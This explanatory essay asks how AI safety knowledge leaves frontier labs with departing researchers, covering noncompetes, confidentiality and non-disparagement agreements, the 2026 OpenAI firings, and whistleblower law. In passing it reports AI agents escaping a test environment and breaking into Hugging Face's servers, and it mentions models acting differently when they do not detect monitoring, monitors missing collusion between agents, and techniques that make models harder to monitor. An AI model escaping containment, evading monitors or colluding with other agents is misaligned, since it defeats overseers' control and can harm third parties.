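The promise had not changed the law by early December 2026. Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities* reports that the late-October Budget gave employers little clarity. Crossland Solicitors report that the Budget promised more details in "early 2027".

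### Is a nonprofit a competitor?

How far a noncompete slows the transfer depends mainly on how it defines competition, and DeepMind's contracts don't appear to be public. English noncompetes often bar people from working for a business that competes with the parts of their employer's business they were closely involved in. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the UK Supreme Court upheld a six-month term of this kind against an executive recruiter after deleting two words that would have stopped her from owning shares in a competitor.

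A term like that would probably not keep a DeepMind researcher from joining METR, the UK's AI Security Institute or a university department, since none of them sells AI models or competes for Google's customers. A startup that sells monitoring tools might count as a competitor, particularly if Google sells similar tools or the startup's main client is OpenAI. Safe Superintelligence, which is trying to become a frontier lab, would count under almost any definition.

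An employer's nonprofit status doesn't settle whether it counts as a competitor under a noncompete. Nonprofit hospitals in the United States enforce noncompetes against doctors, because patients may follow a doctor to a competing hospital. OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit and competed with DeepMind for researchers from the start. A university group can also have close ties to a competitor, for instance if the professor who runs it works part-time at another lab.

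A lab could write a broader noncompete that covered any organisation doing AI research. It might argue that a nonprofit could publish the lab's secrets, which would do more damage than one competitor quietly using them. The researcher could reply that a confidentiality agreement already forbids publishing them, so barring the researcher from the job goes further than necessary. The researcher's argument seems stronger, but few people would want to spend their savings testing it in court.

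There is very little direct evidence on how far noncompetes slow the transfer. Josh Engels announced his move from DeepMind to METR about three weeks after leaving, but the announcement doesn't show when he was free to start work. No published court decision seems to have considered whether an AI safety nonprofit competes with a lab. Former DeepMind staff at outside groups could settle much of this by saying whether they had to wait and which contract term required it.

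Noncompetes might even push some researchers toward outside groups, if the agreements don't cover those groups. For *The Firm Strikes Back* (2011), Matt Marx interviewed 52 inventors in the speech-recognition industry and surveyed about 1,000 engineers in many industries. People with noncompetes were more likely to leave their technical field when they changed jobs, to avoid a lawsuit. An AI researcher in the same position could stay in the field by joining a university or a nonprofit. The gain might be short-lived, since someone waiting six months to join OpenAI may not be much use to a nonprofit that needs four months to train them.

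### What happened when the law changed

The argument that California's ban on noncompetes spreads knowledge began with a comparison of Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district around Boston. In *Regional Advantage* (1994), AnnaLee Saxenian asked why Silicon Valley had pulled ahead in the 1980s. Her interviews suggested that engineers in the Valley changed jobs often and talked freely with people at other companies, while Boston's large computer makers kept staff and ideas inside. She attributed this difference largely to culture. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the law professor Ronald Gilson proposed that it arose because Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California didn't. But the two regions also differed in their industries, investors and luck, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

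In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer used a monthly government survey to follow college-educated men in the computer industry across the country's main computer clusters. On average, 1.95 per cent changed employer in a given month. Living in Silicon Valley raised the rate by 0.8 percentage points, or about 40 per cent of the average. Other computer clusters in California had similar rates to Silicon Valley, which suggests that something about the state explains the higher mobility.

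However, Californians outside the computer industry changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, even though the ban covers them too. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer's theory predicted this, because it holds that job-hopping is most useful in an industry where companies race to improve separate parts of a product and the winner can quickly hire the best people. The figures would also fit a custom of job-hopping in Californian computing that had little to do with the law.

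Michigan provides better evidence because the law there changed apparently by mistake, not in response to the job market or lobbying by technology companies. The state had banned noncompetes since 1905. In 1985 its legislature passed a new competition law and repealed a number of old ones, seemingly without noticing that one of them contained the ban. Employers could then enforce noncompetes.

In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming used patents to track inventors' employers before and after the change. They counted inventors as having moved if they patented for one company and later for another. They compared Michigan with states that continued not to enforce noncompetes, to account for nationwide trends in job changes, and also allowed for changes in the car industry. Inventors in Michigan became about 8 per cent less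 likely to change employers, relative to those in the other states. The drop was larger for specialists in a narrow technical field.

The average may understate the effect on safety researchers who have spent years on one kind of monitoring, because they are so specialized. But patent data show a move only if the inventor patents again at the new employer, so they leave out people who went to a university or stopped inventing. Those moves are among the most important here.

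*Regional Disadvantage?* (2015), a later paper by Marx, Fleming and Jasjit Singh, found that the change also drove inventors out of Michigan to states that didn't enforce noncompetes. The effect was strongest for inventors with the most influential patents. If Britain resembles Michigan, DeepMind's terms may push some researchers toward California, where they would be closer to competing labs and farther from the UK's AI Security Institute.

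Hawaii changed its law in the other direction in 2015, when it banned noncompetes for technology workers. Natarajan Balasubramanian and colleagues found in *Locked In?* (2022) that job changes among those workers rose by about 11 per cent and new employees' pay by about 4 per cent. Hawaii's technology industry is small, but the change in mobility is close in size to Michigan's.

These studies count moves, and a move doesn't necessarily spread knowledge. *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, measures patents instead. It scores how easily employers in each state could enforce noncompetes and uses every change between 1991 and 2014 to estimate the effect. After an average-sized change in employers' favour, a state produced 16 to 19 per cent fewer patents over the next ten years than it otherwise would have.

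A drop in patents could reflect more secrecy rather than less innovation. A company that expects its engineers to leave may patent an invention before they can take it elsewhere, while a company with enforceable noncompetes can keep it secret. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei checked measures of patent quality and concluded that innovation had fallen, because companies weren't just dropping worthless or defensive patents. That makes the secrecy explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since companies may prefer to keep some of their best inventions secret.

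### The case for noncompetes

A company that trains an engineer risks losing them to a competitor. If it can enforce a noncompete, it has more reason to pay for the training and to let the engineer see its most valuable work. Starr found some support for this in *Consider This* (2019). In states with average enforcement, workers in occupations where noncompetes are common received about 14 per cent more training than they would have without enforcement. They weren't paid more, and may have earned less.

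Companies may share more with staff who can't easily leave. In a 2014 survey by Starr, Prescott and Bishara, people who knew about a noncompete before accepting a job earned nearly 10 per cent more than people without one, and were somewhat more likely to have had recent training and to say that their employer shared all job-related information with them. People who found out only after accepting the job had none of these advantages. The results don't prove that noncompetes caused the sharing, because employers may disclose noncompetes early mainly for jobs that involve more confidential information anyway.

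*The Impact of Restricting Labor Mobility on Corporate Investment and Entrepreneurship* (Jessica Jeffers, 2024) uses LinkedIn job histories and changes in state law to study the effects of noncompetes. When noncompetes became easier to enforce, fewer people left their employers and fewer new companies started, but existing companies that depended on skilled staff invested more. Most outside safety groups are young and small, so they look more like the startups that noncompetes discouraged than the established companies that invested more.

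*The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), by the law professors Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman, is the most thorough critique of the view that California's ban helped Silicon Valley overtake Boston. They argue that Boston's computer makers fell behind mainly because they had bet on minicomputers when customers were turning to personal computers, a mistake unrelated to employment contracts. Boston also recovered and built one of the world's strongest biotechnology industries while Massachusetts still enforced noncompetes. They also note that Californian companies had other ways to keep staff, such as shares and trade-secret lawsuits, so the practical difference between the two states was smaller than the statutes suggest. Finally, they dispute how much the studies of inventors' moves can prove.

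Their criticism undermines the claim that section 16600 made Silicon Valley, which nobody has shown and which rests mostly on the histories of two regions. It does much less to weaken the finding that enforceable noncompetes keep some people in their jobs. Michigan and Hawaii changed their laws in opposite directions three decades apart, and in both states job changes rose or fell as that finding would predict. Harm to innovation is likely but less certain, because the evidence relies on patents and reduces complicated state laws to a single score. The gains in training and investment also look real, so noncompetes may increase what a person learns at a company while making it harder to take that knowledge elsewhere.

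The same trade-off could apply inside a frontier lab. If any researcher can join a competitor next week, managers have a reason to restrict who sees unreleased models or hears about failed experiments. Under California's ban, more researchers might leave, but each might know less. However, labs depend on researchers checking each other's work, so too much secrecy would slow them down. No study appears to have compared how freely labs in London and San Francisco share information with their own safety staff.

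An 8 or 11 per cent change in how often people move is also fairly small compared with other influences on a safety researcher's decision, such as pay, access to models and whether they still trust their employer. None of these studies separates moves to competitors from moves to nonprofits, universities or government, and the effect on the latter may well be close to zero where the contract has no garden leave.

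### What a wait costs

The damage from a compulsory wait depends on how quickly know-how goes out of date. One way to estimate the damage is to assume that know-how loses half its value every *h* months, its half-life. The share left after a wait of *t* months is then 0.5^(*t*/*h*). With a half-life of 12 months, a six-month wait leaves about 71 per cent.

The half-lives in this table are assumptions, since nobody seems to have measured how fast safety know-how goes out of date. The waits are the three-month cap on noncompetes that British ministers once promised and the two periods reported at DeepMind.

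| Assumed half-life | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 months | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 12 months | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 5 years | 97% | 93% | 87% |

If the know-how would have been useful continuously as it aged, these percentages also give the share of its total future benefit that remains after the wait. With a six-month half-life, a researcher who waits a year can provide a quarter of the benefit they could have provided by starting at once.

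Some of what a researcher knows loses value faster than the rest. Suppose that on someone's last day, half the value of their knowledge has a half-life of six months and the other half has a half-life of five years. After a year, 25 per cent of the first half and 87 per cent of the second remain, or about 56 per cent of the original value. More than three-quarters of what remains is the slow-ageing kind.

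Facts about particular models and plans probably go out of date fastest, such as which settings work on the current model, how it behaves when it doesn't detect monitoring, and what the lab will train next. Training recipes that AI agents can now easily replace may also become outdated quickly. Research taste should last longer, and so should an understanding of how people in a lab decide whether a model is safe enough to release. For example, Beth Barnes's distrust of easy measurements was still useful at METR years after she left OpenAI.

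How long negative know-how stays useful may depend on why something failed. If a monitor failed because one model wrote its reasoning in an unusual style, the lesson may be worthless for the next model. But the lesson could hold for decades if the people reading the monitor's alerts stopped paying attention after the first hundred false alarms.

Know-how also often loses value suddenly, not smoothly as a half-life implies. If the lab publishes a method three months into a six-month wait, outsiders can use it immediately, and for the remaining three months they lack only the researcher's help in applying it. Other knowledge is useful only before a deadline. A researcher who knows where a lab's tests for collusion are weak could help METR plan its next review of that lab, but only if the wait ends before METR has agreed which records it will ask to see.

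## What do confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements keep leavers from sharing?

Even researchers who can start a new job at once and take no trade secrets have usually promised in writing to keep quiet about what they learned at the lab. Confidentiality agreements forbid them from disclosing or using the lab's non-public information, while non-disparagement agreements forbid them from criticising the lab, even with public facts. Confidentiality agreements keep far more know-how from outside research, because they cover an unpublished failed experiment even if describing it wouldn't embarrass the lab. Non-disparagement agreements mainly suppress opinions about a lab, and both OpenAI and Anthropic backed away from them in 2024.

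### What the promises cover

Technology companies normally have researchers sign a confidentiality agreement when they start work. It typically covers anything non-public about the company's business, such as results, plans, costs and staffing. To enforce it, a lab mainly has to prove that the researcher agreed to it and broke it. The lab doesn't have to show that the information has the economic value of a trade secret.

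Many confidentiality agreements have no end date. Others expire after a few years for ordinary business information but continue for trade secrets. The duty of confidentiality usually ends for any fact that becomes public without the researcher's help, so a former employee can say more each time the lab publishes.

The two kinds of agreement overlap only partly. Suppose someone has left a lab and wants to say one of these things about how it monitors its models:

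| Statement | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement agreement |
|---|---|---|
| "The test in the lab's published report is too easy." | Allows it | Forbids it |
| "The lab tried this monitor, and it failed on long tasks." | Forbids it | May forbid it |
| "Managers ignored a warning about the monitor." | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| "Our new experiment shows that monitors like this fail on long tasks." | Usually allows it | Allows it |

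The statement about a new experiment would help other researchers most, but it carries some risk. If the researcher ran the experiment because they remembered the lab's result, the lab could argue that they had used confidential information, even though they disclosed none.

### When a confidentiality agreement becomes a noncompete

California courts won't enforce every confidentiality agreement as written. David Brown had worked for TGS Management, an investment firm that used computer models to find small price differences and trade on them. His contract defined confidential information to include anything "used or usable in" the firm's business, which was broad enough to cover most of what a trader knows. After Brown left, an arbitrator ruled for TGS in a dispute over his bonuses, and a trial court confirmed the decision.

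In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court reversed the lower court's ruling. It held that the confidentiality terms would bar Brown from working in securities for the rest of his life. The terms were in effect a noncompete, so they were void under section 16600, the state's ban on noncompetes.

An AI lab would face the same problem if its contract covered everything usable in AI research, because nobody can study misalignment without drawing on what they have learned about how models behave. But a researcher who wants to describe a particular unpublished result can rely on *Brown* much less. An agreement that covered only such results would leave them free to do similar work elsewhere, so a court would have little reason to call it a noncompete. The TGS terms were also extreme, and a researcher with milder terms can't know in advance how a court would rule.

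English courts draw a comparable line. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that employees must protect ordinary confidential information while they have the job. Once they leave, the duty the law implies covers only trade secrets and information of similar sensitivity. A Google DeepMind researcher in London may have signed a contract that covers more, though a court could refuse to enforce a term that is too broad.

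### OpenAI's exit papers

The best-documented non-disparagement terms come from OpenAI. From at least 2017, the company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong. They also had to keep the agreement's terms secret "now and forever". In a later version, the company threatened to take vested equity (shares already earned) from people who refused to sign, or to stop them from selling it. For many people, this equity was most of what the company had paid them. One former employee who worked there in 2017 commented on the post that their own exit papers contained no such threat, because OpenAI was then a nonprofit and they had no shares.

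Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported the agreement's terms in Vox that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision allowing it to. Piper then published company documents with his signature that included this power. Within days, OpenAI began writing to former staff to release them from the agreements.

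In some of the letters, OpenAI said it did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others released people only from their promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff. Beth Barnes of METR received this limited release in an informal email. She noted that the original agreement could be changed only in a document signed by both sides, so the email's legal status was unclear.

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* tried to find out which former OpenAI staff were still bound by non-disparagement terms. The name refers to warrant canaries, which are public statements by a company that it has never received a secret government demand for data. Removing the statement suggests that the company has since received one. The post invited former staff to announce that they were free to speak, which would make other people's silence more informative. It estimated that over 500 people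 might have signed the agreement, but only five had publicly reported being released. The estimate came from an incomplete list of former staff, not from signed agreements, and some people on such a list would never have received one.

It was hard to tell why former employees stayed silent. One who had received a release noticed that they were still bound by a promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. They wrote to OpenAI's human resources department for permission to mention the agreement, and the department granted it. They suspected that other people were staying quiet because of the same promise.

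The list included people in senior posts at government institutes and evaluation groups, where an undisclosed duty not to criticise OpenAI could matter a great deal. Several of them replied that they had never signed such an agreement. One commenter, evidently Geoffrey Irving, had left OpenAI before any of his equity vested. Another commenter objected that people in these posts usually don't criticise individual companies anyway, to avoid appearing partisan. A third replied that this made the agreements more worrying, because such a person would have a hidden reason to stay silent on the rare occasions when they needed to speak out.

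Barnes's account suggests that the non-disparagement terms had a modest effect. She had signed them but assumed they didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and she couldn't recall the threat of financial penalties ever affecting a decision. Having signed probably did influence her somewhat, because she wanted labs to see her as someone who keeps agreements and can be trusted with confidential information.

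She thought other pressures did more to stop people in the field from criticising labs. She put confidentiality agreements first, since they rule out any criticism that relies on what someone saw inside. She also mentioned the labs' informal power. A lab that dislikes someone's criticism can lose interest in joint research, enforce its confidentiality rules against them more strictly, or make life harder for their colleagues. Finally, many researchers want to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

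### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two came from Google DeepMind. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't illegal. They asked AI companies to give up non-disparagement agreements over risk-related criticism, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts, and let staff criticise openly as long as they protected trade secrets. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who made risk-related confidential information public after other routes had failed.

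Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied to the letter by agreeing that rigorous debate was crucial and pointing to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticizes the group for calling the company reckless but giving few details. The criticism is fair, but the letter was partly about contracts that forbade giving details, so a reader couldn't tell whether its signatories were holding back strong evidence or didn't have much.

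### What other labs have promised

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, on a smaller scale. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong in July 2024 that some severance agreements had included them, that the company was removing them from its standard terms, and that anyone who had signed one was free to say so. He also said the company wouldn't enforce an old agreement against someone who raised safety concerns. In the October 2024 version of its responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised not to use such clauses in a way that could discourage people from publicly raising safety concerns.

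Google DeepMind's exit terms are mostly unknown. Irving, who worked there after OpenAI, mentioned a temporary nonsolicit clause with its parent company, Alphabet, and called it "way more normal" than OpenAI's terms. Such clauses usually bar someone from recruiting former colleagues for a set time. The clause could still slow the growth of an outside group whose founder wanted to bring along a team.

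Some labs have promised to let departing researchers criticize them, but no frontier lab appears to have told those researchers that they may freely share unpublished safety methods. When OpenAI backed away from non-disparagement agreements in 2024, it left its confidentiality agreements in place. A researcher who left OpenAI the following year could say that its safety work was poor but still couldn't describe the unpublished experiments that had led them to think so.

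### The firings of October 2026

A major recent dispute over confidentiality at a lab involved current staff. OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026, as The Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July incident in which the company's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident.

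OpenAI has given only a general account of why it fired the three researchers. A spokesperson first said that an investigation had confirmed that they mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). At least some of that information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). After the researchers responded publicly, the company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also said that each researcher had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees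 question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

The researchers published their letter on 8 October and gave separate accounts on X. Each described a different reason for dismissal:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The reason he heard was the way he had communicated with METR, with no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
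- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, implying that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
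- Wang says the stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and it hadn't done so. According to the letter, the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without a label. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

They also denied a rumour that they had leaked information for a 1 September article in The Information, about a technique in OpenAI's Astra models that might make the models harder to monitor. The three said they didn't know the source and had no motive to leak, because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such techniques. Another rumour concerned a memo to the board, which they said OpenAI had never raised with them.

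Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. The letter is more restrained, asking OpenAI to keep its September promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators, avoid making its models harder to monitor, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed research leader said that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with these recommendations and didn't fire people for raising concerns.

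Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI hasn't published the rules or described a single breach in detail, and Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company didn't connect the firings to METR or Hugging Face. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says his managers told him. But the researchers are describing their own conduct, and METR declined to comment. Wang's case also differs from her colleagues', because reading an executive's email has nothing to do with helping outside researchers.

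OpenAI and Korbak and colleagues disagree most clearly about the rules. OpenAI called its policies on sensitive information "clear", while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that the company was developing its policies as the work went on. Both accounts could be true if the written rules were strict but managers tolerated more sharing than the rules allowed. OpenAI could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the rules that applied in August and any guidance it gave staff who dealt with METR.

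In a similar case in 2024, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the superalignment team. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, the main official reason was a leak in a brainstorming document he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner said the company told him that a memo he had written about security was the reason it fired him rather than warning him. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal. In both cases, people thought they had removed anything sensitive from what they shared, and the company evidently disagreed.

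### What the dispute may do to leavers

OpenAI can't fire a former employee, but former employees are in other ways more exposed than Balesni was. They have no manager who can approve a document before they share it, and they often have no way of learning that the rules have changed. They may also still hold shares that they can sell only when the lab arranges a sale.

As a result, people who leave will probably say less when it is unclear whether something is general skill or a confidential fact. They might still publish new work but avoid the ten-minute conversation that would tell a colleague which approaches to skip. So far the only evidence of greater caution is the three researchers' report that former colleagues are afraid to speak. Nobody has measured whether current or former lab staff now share less with outsiders.

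Clearer rules would help careful people most, but they could also reduce the total amount of sharing. If OpenAI's lawyers had to write down everything that staff may tell an outside group, they would probably allow less than a relaxed manager did before October. A list of permitted topics would be more useful to outsiders than a list of forbidden ones, because people could share the permitted topics without guessing.

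### Exceptions for warnings

Under section 1833(b) of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, nobody is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for telling a government official or a lawyer about a trade secret in confidence, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity also covers trade secrets included in a court filing made under seal. Employers have to mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements with employees or in a policy that the agreements refer to. If an employer leaves it out, it can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the act from an employee who wasn't given this notice.

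The immunity doesn't help someone who tells METR, a journalist or a university. California's general whistleblower law has the same limit. After the October firings, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, explained that the law protects people who report to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to private organisations or the press. Nolan quotes him as saying the law "probably shouldn't" protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

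Bullock has a reasonable case, since anyone can start a private group and such a group has no public duty to handle secrets properly. But government offices may lack staff who can understand a technical warning. An evaluator that already studies the lab's models could probably judge it faster.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was meant to fill part of the gap for AI. It bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain staff who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people in the company. But the danger has to involve a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The act also protects staff who report that a developer has broken it.

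The whistleblower protections in California's AI law cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed a danger while working on something else might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. Because the law is written for employees, it is unclear how much it helps someone who has already left.

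Congress has been considering broader protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. None of these had become law by late August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues compared them. They considered Grassley's bill the strongest because it would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if the company has broken no law.

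Their example is someone at OpenAI who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body before it happened. It is unclear whether existing law would have protected that person. Grassley's bill would have given them some protection, and the defence bill's version would also cover contractors. But legal protection doesn't remove the difficulty of proving why someone was fired. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders have almost no way to establish the real reason for her firing.

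| Protection | Who may receive the information | What it must concern |
|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | A suspected violation of law |
| California's SB 53 | Certain authorities and people in the company | A catastrophic danger or a breach of the act |
| Grassley's bill (not law in August 2026) | Government bodies or people in the company | A substantial and specific danger, or a violation of law |

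None of these would let a researcher explain a lab's unpublished methods to a nonprofit. Suppose a former employee knows that a lab spent four months on a monitor before finding that it missed collusion between agents. If the lab still relies on that monitor for a dangerous model, the former employee may have a danger to report to the authorities. If the lab has dropped the monitor, nobody is in danger from it, and the law gives no special protection to the lesson, although it could save another group four months of building the same thing.

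A government institute is a partial exception, because its staff are officials as well as researchers. Someone who confidentially reports a suspected violation of US law to a federal AI institute could teach its staff a good deal about how a lab tests its models. But the immunity covers disclosures made solely to report or investigate the violation, so a general seminar on the lab's methods wouldn't qualify.

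### How careful leavers work

Departing researchers can avoid many of these problems by relying on public sources. Aschenbrenner wrote that *Situational Awareness*, his long June 2024 essay on the future of AI, drew on public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip. Readers can't tell how much his time at OpenAI helped him choose among public claims. That judgement is probably what makes a former insider's essay worth reading, and using it doesn't reveal any particular secret.

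Rebuilding a technical result takes more work. A researcher who remembers that a method failed can look for a published result that supports the same conclusion, or propose a broad experiment testing several methods. Software companies have long used a stricter procedure called a clean room. In the 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used one to make a legal substitute for the basic software in IBM's personal computer. One group of engineers studied IBM's version and described what it did, and a separate group that had never seen IBM's code wrote the new one.

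A nonprofit could borrow part of this by having colleagues who never worked at the lab design and run an experiment. If they reached the lab's result on their own, the nonprofit could defend itself much better against an accusation of copying. But this would keep the new employee off the project where they could help most. Phoenix's first group was also studying a product anyone could buy, whereas a former lab researcher who described an unpublished method to colleagues would already have broken their promise.

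Stepping back from a project can protect both the researcher and the new employer's credibility. Someone who joins METR from Anthropic's safety team, as Joe Benton did, may later have to judge their former colleagues' work or their own. The law requires officials in the US executive branch to stay out of decisions that would directly affect their own financial interests unless they get a waiver, but nonprofits can set their own rules. Departing safety researchers have said little in public about which projects they stayed out of, so it's hard to tell how much know-how goes unused for this reason.

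Shares in a former employer create a conflict of interest even if nobody mentions them. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but OpenAI offered only occasional chances to do so. It also didn't let her donate the shares or give them to another employee, so in September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to give away 80 per cent of their eventual value. Someone who can't sell can disclose the holding so that readers can allow for it, but the financial interest remains.

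The simplest precaution is to ask the lab. The former OpenAI employee who wanted to mention their old non-disparagement agreement got permission with one email. A lab would find it harder to approve a request to describe a failed experiment, because somebody would have to check that the details wouldn't help a competitor, and the lab would gain little from the effort. Asking also tells the lab what the researcher hopes to publish. A refusal would leave the researcher worse off, since they could no longer say they had thought the material was safe to share.

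## Is leaving a good way to get safety knowledge out of the labs?

Leaving a lab is a good way to spread skill and judgement, but not detailed or recent facts about the lab's models. Departing researchers can't legally share many of those facts, and the ones they remember go out of date. An outside evaluator with a contract can see far more, although the lab may decide how much of the evidence others can read.

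Most public argument about whether safety researchers should leave the labs is about whether it is right to help a company that builds dangerous systems. Two essays on opposite sides of that argument, by Yoshua Bengio and Joe Carlsmith, also bear on who learns what and who can use that knowledge.

### Bengio's case for leaving

Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal whose work helped create modern AI, addressed an open letter to lab researchers on 8 October 2026. His argument in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) has roughly five premises:

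1. AI companies are building ever more capable systems that nobody knows how to control, and recent incidents show that the danger isn't remote.
2. Safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with getting the next model out.
3. Neither company leaders nor governments are likely to fix this in time.
4. Outside organisations have a realistic path to AI that stays under human control.
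5. Those organisations are short of time and people.

He concludes that anyone who truly puts safety first should leave.

The premises about danger and racing are reasons not to make a lab stronger, but they don't show that a researcher's knowledge would be more useful elsewhere. Someone whose work does nothing to slow the race might still publish a monitoring method that outsiders use every day.

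What outside organisations can do matters more here. Bengio's main example is LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work and that he has a plan to secure billions more. Small nonprofits often can't afford to use what a new employee knows, and that much money would partly solve this problem. Critics doubt that Bengio's approach can be ready in time, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. LawZero's design also differs from the labs', so a researcher's ability to spot suspicious test results would probably transfer better than their knowledge of how to tune Claude.

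Bengio is recruiting for his own side, but he concedes the main argument against leaving, which is that lab staff "have access to vastly more information and resources than the public does". He also quotes Jacob Coxon's description of colleagues at Anthropic who had accepted the race as inevitable and concentrated on making their own work safe. If that attitude is common, much of what they learn will stay inside the labs because nobody takes responsibility for telling outsiders. But Coxon was describing his impression of the atmosphere, and he didn't work on safety.

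### Carlsmith's case for joining

Nobody at a frontier lab appears to have published a direct reply to Bengio. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), published eleven months earlier, is the nearest thing to one, and it explains a move into a lab. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, after almost seven years to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

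Carlsmith is about as worried as Bengio about the danger. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. But he expected to learn a lot at Anthropic, even if he didn't stay. He had been writing a fairly abstract series on how to solve the alignment problem, and wanted to find out what he had missed. He also wanted to work with the people most likely to put such ideas into practice.

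Carlsmith says a frontier lab is unusually well placed to run alignment research on the most capable models, share the results as a public good, and show the world examples of alarming model behaviour. However, he distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic doing these things at serious cost to its business.

Bengio and Carlsmith therefore disagree less about the danger than about whether a lab will act on what its safety staff know. A lab probably will if the fix also improves the product, such as a way to stop a model from flattering its users, but it is less likely to if the fix means a six-month delay. Knowledge that calls for such a delay may do more good with a regulator or an outside group that can pressure the lab, if anyone can lawfully share it with them.

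Carlsmith also worried about losing his freedom to speak. He and Anthropic agreed that the company would have to approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write freely about other subjects in his own name. If he ended up writing less than he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. Because an employee with such an arrangement can ask the lab to clear a result, they may be able to publish more technical detail than a former employee could, though a former employee is usually better placed to criticise the lab's decisions.

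He admitted that Anthropic may already be absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could encourage groupthink and leave other organisations short of people. He joined anyway because he thought he could do this job better there than elsewhere.

### Giving up what comes next

Researchers who leave a lab can't see its next model, failed experiment or incident. Bengio's concession points to this drawback, which is larger for knowledge of particular models than for research taste, because taste goes out of date slowly.

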